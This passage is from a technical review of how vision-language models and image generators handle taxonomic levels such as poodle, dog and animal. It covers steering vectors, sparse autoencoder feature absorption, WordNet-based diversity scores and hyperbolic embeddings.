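They withheld the general names in two ways. One removed random pairs of specific and general names, so the training might include the question about birds for crows but not for parrots. The other removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 general names altogether, and in the most extreme condition all 53. The models still recognised the withheld categories in new photographs more often than chance. Models with a randomly initialised language model learned the specific categories but did little better than chance on general names that were absent from training,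 so the link from "koala" to "animal" came from the language model's earlier training on text.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the language model simply follows a rule that anything labelled "crow" is a bird, by training projectors on false labels. One version shuffled labels within a general category, so "crow" might label photographs of penguins. The other shuffled them across categories, so "crow" might label kayaks and "cardinal" might label hummus. These are the results for the largest language model, Qwen3-8B, with all 53 general names withheld. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, in per cent.

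| Training labels | Macro F1 on general names |
|---|---|
| True | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within general categories | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across general categories | 50.0 |
| No model, always the more common answer | 39.2 |

Random guessing would also score about 50, so shuffling across categories seems to have destroyed the ability completely. The language model can apply the rule only when the members of a category look somewhat alike. General categories whose members looked more alike also got higher scores, while the language model's knowledge of a category in text made no detectable difference.

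In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues swapped the labels of whole categories, so that school supplies had the names of birds. This kept the pictures in each group as similar as before. The score was 51.5 with the swap and 57.5 without it, not a statistically significant difference. A coin flip would score about 50, so the experiment provides little evidence either way. Xu and colleagues count both scores as above chance because they compare them with 34.7, the score for always giving the more common answer.

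The main result means that the word "animal" in a steered caption is weak evidence that the model represents the image more generally. The image tokens may still encode "koala" while the language model supplies "animal". However, the experiment used yes-or-no questions, and ordinary captioners learn both specific and general names from captions. The models also did worse on the most general categories, such as "hardware", which includes "tool" and "kitchen tool", but only three of the 53 categories were at that level.

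### Right about the species, wrong about the family

The language model may also supply the wrong general name. Tan and colleagues, who built the corrected taxonomies, asked models about every level of a picture's path through the taxonomy, such as a bird's order, family, genus and species. Each question offered four names from the same level. The three wrong names were the ones that SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, rated most similar to the picture. Their main score, hierarchical consistent accuracy, is the share of pictures for which the model picks the right name at every level.

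| Model | Birds, species | Birds, every level | Plants, species | Plants, every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 44.2% | 11.5% | 27.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.5% | 43.8% | 41.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75.0% | 66.4% | 55.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 82.0% | 63.0% | 35.5% |

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time at the species level. Newer models may do better, but the gaps in the table matter for upward edits. If a model can name a species and still choose the wrong family, an edit that correctly removes the species may still produce a false caption.

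Tan and colleagues argue that the language model is the bottleneck in open models. They trained linear classifiers on the image tokens just after the encoder, after the projector and at the last layer of the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the classifiers scored about the same at all three points and were more accurate than the model's own answers, so the visual information seems to survive through to the last layer. When they replaced the picture with the correct species name, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model got every level right for only 64% of the birds and 64% of the plants. Fine-tuning on questions about plant pictures also improved plant consistency more in text (by 20.7 points) than on pictures (by 11.7).

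The text-only result is the strongest of these. The classifiers were trained on labelled examples at every level, which may explain part of their lead. The fine-tuning result doesn't hold for birds, where the gains were about equal (2.3 points in text and 2.4 on pictures). GPT-4o is an exception to the argument, since it got every level right for 96.9% of animals in text but only 43.0% from pictures. Tan and colleagues limit their claim to open models.

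Other experiments also point to more than one cause. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, swapped the language model and image encoder in LLaVA-type models. A better language model added about 7.5 points on both fine-grained categories and general visual questions. A better image encoder added 4.5 points on fine-grained categories, given enough pretraining, but only 1.2 on general questions. They also found that Molmo got 68.4% on five-choice questions about fine-grained categories, while its CLIP encoder got 86.7%. The encoder therefore contains some information about the category that never affects the answer.

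The size of this gap depends on the subject. For remote-sensing images, *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* reports that a linear classifier on Qwen2.5-VL's visual features was right 93.2% of the time, against 70.1% for the model's multiple-choice answers. For aircraft, the classifier was right only 62.1% of the time and the model 94.8%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the classifier has to choose among all the classes rather than from multiple-choice options, but the aircraft result gives no evidence that the language model fails to use good visual information.

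The order in which a model names categories may also matter. Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, trained a model to list a plant's whole taxonomic path from a picture. When the model got the species right, it got the whole path right 79.1% of the time. This rose to 99.5% when the prompt included the species name. A captioner that first writes "poodle" and then generalises might make fewer mistakes than one steered directly to the parent category, which is another reason to compare steering with a prompt.

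A model can show hierarchical orthogonality and still fail to name a category's parent. Tan and colleagues found this geometry in Qwen2.5-7B, both before and after its vision-language training, although the model did poorly on their taxonomy questions. Linear classifiers could recover nearly every plant's full taxonomic path from the deeper layers of the vision-language version.

### What visual training changes

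Even if the general names come from text, training on images might change how a language model organises them. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compares seven language models with vision-language models built on them. Its test, TaxonomiGQA, replaces pictures with written descriptions so that both kinds of model can take it. A description might mention a dog, and the question might ask whether the scene contains any mammals. Each question has four variants that name a wrong category, such as "fruit", and a model has to answer all five correctly. The test has 148,020 questions about 1,342 scenes.

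The vision-language model did better in every pair except LLaVA-1.5's, six of the seven, even though the test contains no pictures. The advantage did not seem to come from extra knowledge, because the two models in most pairs scored about equally when Qin and colleagues asked them directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal. Qin and colleagues also compared the models' output vectors for WordNet categories, using the coordinates of Park and colleagues. In every pair, the two models' similarities between categories had a correlation of at least 0.95.

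The models differed in how they used this knowledge in context. In the Qwen2.5 pair, in most layers, the similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question predicted correct answers better in the vision-language model than in the text-only one. This is a correlation in one pair of models, and Qin and colleagues note that they have no causal evidence. They also found that the vision-language model did better on categories whose members look alike, which fits the results of Xu and colleagues.

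The high correlations suggest that a steering direction from a text-only model may still fit the vision-language model built on it, at least at the output layer. But if context determines whether a model uses the category information it has learned, a vector could also make the model output "dog" by changing whether it uses that information, without changing how it represents the breed.

### Telling a changed percept from a changed word

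Editing the image tokens seems more likely to change what the model sees, while editing the text position just before the noun seems more likely to change the word it uses. The location of the edit isn't conclusive, because a weak edit to the image tokens might only make the breed less certain, and the language model might then fall back on its usual word, "dog".

Text can also affect the model's answer by changing the image tokens. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a question about one object sharpens the representation of that object's attributes in later layers. Freezing the object's image tokens partway through the model blocked this change and made the model less confident in its answer.

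A steering vector may even change whether a model relies on the image or on memorised knowledge. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) builds vectors that control this. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) also studies how far models rely on the image. In that paper, one learned vector raised average accuracy across six models from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random vector lowered it to 5.9%.

Follow-up questions are a more direct test. The researcher keeps the edit on, shows the same photograph in a new conversation, and asks about the breed, the coat, the ear shape and something unrelated, such as the sofa. The conversation has to be new because the word "dog" in an earlier caption could influence the answers.

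| Breed | Coat and ears | Sofa | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Changed word |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The breed is lost, but its visible marks remain |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Changed percept that includes the marks of the breed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | General damage |

The breed question should have lettered options, because an edit that only suppresses the word "poodle" would also spoil the answer to "What breed is this?" The questions about the coat and ears should depend on the photograph, not just the breed. A model can answer "curly" without looking at the coat because poodles usually have curly coats, so a closely clipped poodle is a better test. Rajaram and colleagues' indirect questions have this weakness, because a language model can answer them from the category name alone.

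The researcher should also count only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* found that, on bird photographs, InternVL3 was right about colours 47.4% of the time and about shapes 31.0% of the time. For tail shape, it was right 10.4% of the time. If a model is equally poor at judging dogs' ears, a wrong answer about them after an edit is weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

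Classifiers on the model's activations could supplement the questions. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) trains a small network to read the layout of a grid from the image encoder and compares its output with what the full model writes. After a steering edit, however, a newly trained classifier can mislead. If the edit subtracts the same vector from two pictures' activations, h₁ and h₂, their difference stays the same:

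(h₁ − αv) − (h₂ − αv) = h₁ − h₂

At the point of the edit, a classifier trained after the edit could therefore separate poodles from corgis exactly as well as before, even if the model's later layers treat both as some other breed. The shift would change the output of a classifier trained before the edit. Projection, however, can remove some of the information that distinguishes the two breeds.

Researchers can also check which tokens carry the effect. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) copies activations from one image into the processing of another to see how the output changes. After editing the image tokens, a researcher could restore their original activations one layer later. If the caption still used "dog", the edit's effect would already have reached the text tokens.

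No study seems to have used such follow-up questions to test captions steered from a breed to "dog". The closest evidence is that LLaVA-1.6 chose an age for the ambiguous drawings of a woman once the question offered both, so its earlier omission of the age looks more like a habit of wording than missing visual information.

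## Do sparse autoencoder features give separate controls for each level?

Subtracting averages gives a researcher one concept direction at a time, and only for labelled categories. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once from unlabelled activations. If one direction represented "dog" and another represented only what distinguishes a poodle from other dogs, a researcher could move from "poodle" up to "dog" by switching off only the second.

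### Turning a feature up or down

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x, such as the vector at one image token, and turns it into a long list z of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds x from this list:

z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ

W is the encoder's weight matrix, b is a fixed offset, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ with as many entries as x. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping most features inactive. Some SAEs limit the active features by penalizing the sum of the activations. Others, called TopK SAEs, keep only the k largest activations.

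To steer with a feature, the researcher replaces its activation zᵢ with another number and passes the new reconstruction to the rest of the model. This changes the reconstruction by a multiple of wᵢ, so it is an ordinary steering edit with wᵢ as the concept direction. Switching a feature off removes only as much of the concept as the image contains, as projection does. But unlike projection, it leaves an image unchanged if the feature is inactive, as the poodle feature is in a photograph of a corgi.

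An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so using it may change a caption even when no feature has been edited. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that an SAE with 20 active features reproduced 66.8% of the variance in the activations of CLIP's last layer. One remedy is to add the reconstruction error, x − x̂, back in, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues did with text-only models in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

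### Why switching off "poodle" can remove "dog"

Let f₁ be the model's direction for "dog" and f₂ the direction for what distinguishes a poodle from other dogs. Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, as hierarchical orthogonality requires, and that a photograph of a poodle has the activation f₁ + f₂. Ideally, the SAE would learn one feature with direction f₁ and another with direction f₂. Both would be active for a poodle, and switching off the second would leave f₁.

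In a larger dictionary, a general feature often splits into several specific ones. Chanin and colleagues give the example of "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry". If "dog" split into one feature per breed, switching off a breed's feature would remove the whole animal, but a researcher would at least notice that the dictionary had no "dog" feature. Feature absorption is harder to spot because the SAE still has a feature that looks like "dog" and is active for most dogs, even though the poodle feature now contains part of the dog direction.

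A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much. The dog feature keeps the direction f₁, while the poodle feature's direction becomes f₂ + δf₁. The encoder compensates by lowering the dog feature's activation on poodles from 1 to 1 − δ. The SAE then rebuilds the photograph as

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is still exact. But if the researcher switches the poodle feature off, the second bracket disappears and only (1 − δ)f₁ remains.

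| δ | Dog feature's activation on a poodle | Sum of both activations | Share of "dog" left after switching "poodle" off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third column shows why training favours absorption. The sum of the activations falls as δ rises, and the reconstruction doesn't get any worse. If a share p₁₁ of the inputs are poodles and a share p₁₀ are other dogs, the average sum is

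p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With 5% poodles and 20% other dogs, it falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The proof assumes that the specific concept never occurs without the general one, which is always true in a taxonomy because every poodle is a dog. It also assumes that f₁ and f₂ are exactly orthogonal, so absorption can occur in the SAE even when the model represents the two concepts in orthogonal directions.

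Absorption interferes less with other edits. Turning on the poodle feature in a photograph of an average dog gives (1 + δ)f₁ + f₂, which is still a poodle with a somewhat stronger dog component. In a photograph without a dog, absorption helps, because the poodle feature also adds part of "dog". An SAE could therefore do well in experiments that insert concepts and still fail at upward edits.

In principle, the researcher could repair an upward edit by raising the dog feature back to 1 after switching "poodle" off, but they would need to know which general feature the poodle feature has absorbed, and how much of it. With full absorption, the dog feature is inactive on poodles, so the researcher can't identify it from the list of active features.

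### Absorption in trained SAEs

Chanin and colleagues first trained small SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the specific feature occurred only together with the general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature completely. Small changes to the data made absorption partial. When the strength of the general feature varied slightly, its activation was 0.22 instead of 1 on an input that contained both features at full strength. When the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time, the activation was 0.67. By the formula above, switching off the specific feature would leave about a fifth of the general one in the first case and two thirds in the second.

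They then studied how real SAEs for Gemma-2-2B represent the first letters of words. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S", but it was inactive on the word "short". A feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed that component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect, so the reduction had come from the component.

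They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive. The evidence comes from spelling in text-only models, so it applies only indirectly to dogs in pictures, but the cause they identify isn't specific to text.

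### Designs that protect the general feature

Matryoshka SAEs have to reconstruct each activation several times with different numbers of features. In the version from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the dictionaries are nested, so the first 96 features might have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary. The first group has so few features that they have to cover broad categories.

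The δ model shows how this can reduce absorption. Suppose "dog" is in the first group and "poodle" isn't. On a poodle, the first group can rebuild only (1 − δ)f₁, so its squared error is 1 + δ² instead of 1. If training also penalizes the sum of the activations, multiplied by λ, absorption adds δ² to the loss and subtracts λδ. For λ below 2, the loss is now lowest at δ = λ/2 instead of δ = 1, so a small λ leaves only a little absorption. Grouping doesn't reduce absorption this way if "dog" and "poodle" are in the same group.

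A second version keeps one dictionary and nests the sets of active features used to rebuild the activation. It uses the 64 most active features, then the 128 most active, and so on until it uses all of them. This probably weakens the pressure toward absorption because most of the reconstructions can include both the general and the specific feature.

H-SAE builds a two-level hierarchy into the network. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with 361 parent features and 16 children for each parent. For each input, H-SAE selects 32 parents and then one child for each. A child can't be active without its parent, so the design rules out full absorption.

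### A test of six designs on images

Grandien and colleagues compared H-SAE and the two Matryoshka versions with an ordinary TopK SAE, EWG-SAE and MP-SAE. EWG-SAE divides its features into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. MP-SAE chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. The researchers trained all six SAEs on activations from CLIP, from DINOv2 and from the residual stream of Gemma-4 E2B, a multimodal language model. Each SAE had about 6,100 features, and they kept the 64 most active per input during evaluation.

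Except for H-SAE, these designs don't specify which features are parents of which, so the researchers inferred the links from a separate set of images. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific one was, counting strong activations more heavily. They then removed small isolated groups, features with very many children, and links that skipped a level.

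They judged the resulting hierarchies by seven requirements, which apply to "dog" and its breeds as follows.

| Requirement | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | The pictures that activate a feature resemble each other |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Pictures for "poodle" are more alike than pictures for "dog" |
| Sibling similarity | Pictures for different breeds resemble each other |
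| Activation implication | When "poodle" is active, so is "dog" |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, "dog" is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When "dog" is active, at least one breed often is too |
| Conditional correlation | When a breed is more strongly active, so is "dog" |

The measures of resemblance use image embeddings, not human judgment. In a check that applied some of them to ImageNet's class hierarchy, the child class scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs.

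Most of the learned hierarchies were shallow. The table gives the average number of features at each level for CLIP, over three training runs.

| SAE | Top level | Second level | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 161 | 1,880 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 139 | 833 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 84 | 926 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 371 | 1,823 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 361 | 5,776 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

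Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had many features below the second level. Its first two levels clearly differed in generality, but the deeper ones were about equally specific. Some of the depth may come from near-duplicates. For around 1,700 of its roughly 3,300 linked features, the activating images overlapped by more than half with those of the closest sibling. This matters for steering because switching off one of two duplicate "poodle" features would leave the other active.

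The ordinary TopK SAE already grouped features sensibly, with general parents and similar siblings, but its parents and children often activated inconsistently. EWG-SAE was no better. Nested dictionaries reduced absorption, but their features were mostly abstract and the parents weren't clearly more general than their children. Nested sparsity generally gave more consistent activations than nested dictionaries. H-SAE's parents and children were active together, as its design guarantees, but many of the children had no recognisable meaning. For example, one parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

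These trends were similar for all three encoders, which suggests that the difficulty comes from how researchers train SAEs rather than from the image representations. However, the hierarchies depend on the 90% rule. If a poodle feature has fully absorbed "dog", it is never active at the same time as the dog feature, so the rule can't link them and the study may miss the worst cases of absorption.

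It did find a milder form of absorption in every design, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Parent and child are both active, but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. The correlation between the two was positive on average, but each SAE had a substantial number of groups in which it was negative.

The δ model predicts this. If a photograph contains the dog component with strength a and the poodle component with strength b, the dog feature's activation is a − δb, or zero if that is negative. With a = 1 and δ = 0.4, the activation is 0.8 for a doubtful poodle (b = 0.5) but only 0.2 for an unmistakable one (b = 2). Switching off the poodle feature would leave these activations unchanged, so the edit would do the most damage to the clearest pictures of poodles. The study measured features but didn't steer any outputs, so it did not test this prediction.

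### Learned levels and taxonomic levels

Even a clean hierarchy of features may not be a taxonomy. In the SAE with nested sparsity trained on CLIP, a feature for "pool" had child features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which places the two kinds of pool close together because they share a word. Moving up from "swimming pool" to "pool" would give a true caption, but moving back down this hierarchy could lead to billiards instead of a swimming pool.

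Another group placed angels under birds, probably because of their wings, and eggs under chickens. An egg isn't a kind of chicken, so replacing "egg" with "chicken" would make a caption false. The study's definition of a hierarchy allows such links, including "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis".

The feature groups of one Matryoshka SAE matched the levels of biological taxonomy only loosely. An appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the SAE, which was trained on wildlife photographs and had five groups of features, sized to fit the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, the researchers took the 16 pictures that activated it most and measured how far down the taxonomy the species in them still belonged together. With kingdom scored as 1 and family as 5, a perfect match would give the five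 groups averages of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The measured averages were 3.3, 2.9, 3.9, 3.9 and 4.1.

Later groups tended to be more specific, but the features in the "kingdom" group looked more like features for classes or orders. The measure may make features look more specific than they are, because a feature for animals in general could happen to respond most strongly to 16 pictures of birds.

### Steering captions with SAE features

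SAE features can change what a captioner writes. Pach and colleagues inserted a Matryoshka SAE after the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested 100 features, setting one at a time to a chosen value at every image token. To insert a concept, they raised its feature's value and gave the model requests such as inventing a holiday. To suppress a concept, they made the value negative and asked the model to describe the image. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results, and the baseline was difference-in-means steering.

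| Outcome | SAE feature | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still follows the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressed concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content remains | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The suppression results are better evidence about leakage because the two methods removed the target about equally often. The SAE features preserved unrelated content twice as often as the other method. The preservation test used unrelated images, though, so it doesn't show whether a caption would still mention a red sofa after the poodle on it is removed from the caption.

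Steering a group of features works better than steering one. Zhao and colleagues, whose SAE++ learns such groups, tested ten groups on 100 COCO pictures each, using Qwen3-VL-4B. These are the success rates, averaged over four language model judges.

| Edit | Concept inserted | Concept suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0% |
| Random features | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Group from a Matryoshka SAE | 40.9% | 23.6% |
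| Best single feature from SAE++ | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole group from SAE++ | 71.0% | 40.1% |

Steering a group of features could get around absorption when the aim is to remove a general category. If the dog direction is spread over many breed features, suppressing all of them removes more of it than suppressing the "dog" feature alone. Steering many features probably also increases the total steering strength, which may explain part of the advantage. The judges checked only whether the concept appeared or disappeared, so the figures don't measure moves between levels.

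### Finding a feature that works

A feature that clearly represents "poodle" may still be a poor control. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) gave each of the 65,536 features of an SAE for CLIP two scores. The interpretability score measures how well a feature's activations match one of 1,197 named concepts. For the steerability score, they showed LLaVA a white image, set the feature to a fixed high value, and asked what the image showed. They then measured how similar the one-word answer was to the concept's name.

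Of the features, 38.7% were above average for interpretability and 43.9% for steerability. Only 18.8% were above average on both, while 36.3% were below average on both. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17% would be above average on both, so knowing that a feature has a clear meaning does little to help a researcher predict whether it can steer.

The SAE may also lack a feature for a given category. It covered 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two larger sets of concepts related to ImageNet, even though it was trained on ImageNet. Separate control of each level in a sequence such as poodle, dog, mammal, animal requires a usable feature for every level, and gaps like these would often leave some levels without one.

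Kulkarni and colleagues therefore remove the features with the lowest combined scores and train additional ones for concepts that the user names. On average, this raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% across two LLaVA-type captioners and UnCLIP, an image generator that works from CLIP image embeddings. A user could name both "dog" and "poodle", so neither feature would be missing. But the steerability score doesn't measure whether the new poodle feature would leave "dog" intact, because it is based on steering a white image, which has no category to make more general or more specific.

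### Outputs that changed level

A few outputs changed level in the experiments by Pach and colleagues, though the edits were not designed to do this. When they suppressed the feature for knives, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out. "Utensils" is more general than "knives", but "wooden" was a mistake. Suppressing the "laptop" feature first produced a computer monitor, which is closer to a change to another category at the same level.

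The clearest case is a feature for golden retrievers. When the researchers turned it up, it could produce any dog-related output. They suggest that LLaVA may have a limited ability to distinguish fine categories, or that its language model and image encoder may be imperfectly aligned. Absorption is another possible explanation. If the feature's direction is f₂ + δf₁, turning it up also adds the "dog" direction f₁, and the language model may respond mainly to f₁.

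The test that Chanin and colleagues used on "short" could help separate these explanations. A researcher would remove the dog direction from the golden retriever feature and turn the feature up again, this time with a photograph of another breed, so that the picture still showed a dog. If the caption changes to "golden retriever", the absorbed dog component was probably hiding the breed. If the caption still mentions only a dog, the limit is more likely in how the captioner uses the breed information.

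## Can generated images be made more generic or more specific?

Any picture of a dog shows a particular dog, so moving an image generator's output up the taxonomy means getting a wider spread of breeds across many pictures. "More generic" can also mean that a single picture loses identifying detail and shows a dog of no recognisable breed.

A spread of images across breeds is closer to what a taxonomy describes than a single image that blends them, because "dog" covers all the breeds. A single vague picture may still work for "dog", but probably not for "animal", which is above the basic level.

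### Scoring spread with WordNet

Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, proposed two scores for how well image generators handle general words. Their prompts, such as "An image of a dog," covered every WordNet category above the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each generator produced 32 images per prompt, and an ImageNet classifier gave each image a probability for every class.

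The in-subtree probability adds up a picture's probabilities for the classes below the prompt's category, and averages this sum over the pictures. For "dog", it measures how surely the pictures show dogs. The subtree coverage score measures variety. It considers only the classes below the category and rescales each picture's probabilities for them to add up to 1. If pₓ(y) is the rescaled probability of class y for picture x, and p̄(y) is its average over all the pictures, then

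coverage = average over pictures of Σ pₓ(y) log(pₓ(y) / p̄(y))

where the sum runs over the classes y. The score is zero when all the pictures have the same probabilities. It is high when each picture clearly shows one class and different pictures show different classes. The table applies both formulas to three imaginary sets of 32 pictures.

| Pictures for "a dog" | In-subtree probability | Coverage |
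|---|---|---|
| All pugs | 1 | 0 |
| Eight each of pugs, beagles, dalmatians and toy poodles | 1 | 1.39 |
| All an even blend of the four breeds | 1 | 0 |

Coverage therefore rewards a wider spread and gives no credit for vague pictures.

The two scores, in-subtree probability and coverage, would suit an upward edit. A researcher could steer the prompt "a poodle", score the pictures as if the prompt had been "a dog", and compare them with pictures from an unsteered "a dog" prompt. If the edit only changed poodles into corgis, in-subtree probability would stay high but coverage would stay low. If it produced cats, in-subtree probability would fall. For a downward edit from "dog" to "poodle", the researcher would check whether the probability of the poodle classes rises.

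Baryshnikov and Ryabinin tested five generators, all of them now old. They averaged each score over all the prompts and divided it by its maximum.

| Generator | In-subtree probability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Latent Diffusion | 0.217 | 0.182 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.329 | 0.256 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.297 | 0.233 |
| unCLIP | 0.352 | 0.194 |

The tested version of unCLIP most reliably generated the right kind of object, but its images were less varied than either Stable Diffusion model's. Human raters saw the same difference. Compared with Stable Diffusion 1.4, they judged unCLIP's image a better match for the prompt 49.1% of the time, but its set of images more varied only 26.8% of the time.

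The probabilities are low partly because many WordNet categories are obscure ("phalanger") or have names that more commonly mean something else ("landing"). The probabilities also depend on the classifier. Stable Diffusion 1.4's in-subtree probability ranged from 0.277 to 0.349 across three classifiers, although the ranking of the generators hardly changed.

Weakening classifier-free guidance can also make generated pictures more varied, without any concept direction. This guidance, which Kornblith and colleagues adapted for captions, controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. When Baryshnikov and Ryabinin lowered the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 7.5 to 2.5, coverage rose by 0.033 and the in-subtree probability fell by 0.060. A steering study should therefore check that its vector increases the variety of breeds with a smaller loss of accuracy than weaker guidance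 causes.

A later benchmark, *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?* (Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues, 2025), compared 12 systems on WordNet categories, including newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. Each system supplied one picture per category, so the benchmark can't show how much a generator's pictures of a category vary, such as whether it draws only one breed for "dog". Human raters and GPT-4 both ranked FLUX and Playground highest when the prompt included a definition.

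The benchmark also has a specificity score, which is meant to show whether a picture fits its own category better than the sibling categories. As printed, however, the formula divides the picture's CLIP similarity to the category's ancestors by its similarity to the siblings, and leaves out the category itself. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the highest specificity score on several sets of categories, although raters didn't much like its pictures. There seem to be no published scores of either kind for the generators of 2026.

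### A space with room for a tree

Some researchers have tried to build the hierarchy into the embedding space, so that an embedding's position shows how general it is. They use hyperbolic space, which expands much faster with distance from the centre than flat space does. A circle of radius 6 has a circumference of 37.7 in a flat plane, but 2π sinh(6), or about 1,267, in a hyperbolic plane with the standard curvature of −1.

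A tree needs this kind of growth. If every category has three children, there are 729 categories six levels down. Evenly spaced, they would be about 1.7 apart on the hyperbolic circle but only about 0.05 apart on the flat one. So a general category can sit near the centre, close to many others, while specific categories sit far apart near the edge. Flat space also has plenty of room in hundreds of dimensions, so lack of space alone doesn't justify switching to hyperbolic space.

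Shortest paths also behave differently. In hyperbolic space they bend toward the centre, so the midpoint between two points is much closer to the centre than the points themselves. For two points at distance r from the centre, with an angle θ between their directions, the midpoint's distance m from the centre satisfies

tanh(m) = tanh(r) cos(θ/2)

| r | θ | Midpoint's distance in flat space | In hyperbolic space |
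|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10° | 5.98 | 3.13 |
| 6 | 90° | 4.24 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 90° | 0.212 | 0.209 |

If similar categories lie in similar directions, the midpoint of two dog breeds is a moderate distance from the centre, while the midpoint of a dog and a flower is near the centre. This resembles a taxonomy, where two breeds share a fairly specific ancestor and a dog and a flower share only a very general one. The effect almost disappears when all the points are close to the centre, as in the last row.

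### Walking toward the centre

In *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations*, Desai, Nickel and colleagues (2023) trained MERU, a CLIP-like model with hyperbolic embeddings, on 12 million pairs of images and texts. Part of the training treats each caption as more general than its image by pushing the image into a cone that extends outward from the caption. To look for a hierarchy, they moved from a photograph's embedding to the centre of the space in 50 equal steps and retrieved the closest text from a fixed collection at each step.

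For a photograph of a Bengal cat, the walk retrieved a full caption, then "bengal", "cat" and "domestic". For a white horse, it retrieved "white horse", "equine", "equestrian", "beauty", "female" and "fluffy". The first few steps go up a taxonomy, but the later ones don't. The walk only retrieves existing text, so it can't show what a picture of "equine" in general would look like.

The geometry helps explain the drift. The path to the centre is a straight line, so only the length of the embedding changes. If space is nearly flat, the squared distance between a text y and the point tx, which is a fraction t of the way from the centre to the image x, is

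t²‖x‖² − 2t(x · y) + ‖y‖²

As t approaches zero, the last term determines which text is closest. Near the centre, the closest texts are therefore those with the shortest embedding vectors, whether or not they name a broader category that includes the photograph's subject.

Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, found that space is nearly flat where MERU and two of its successors place their embeddings. All the images lay within 0.4 of the centre, where distances differ from flat ones by at most about 2%. They also tested 100 pairs of parent and child categories, such as a general class of animals and one of its members. In the released models, children lay further out than their parents no more often than in randomly re-matched pairs. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 13.5 percentage points or more, so a weaker order may exist. A separate test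 found a small difference between levels within branches in one version of MERU.

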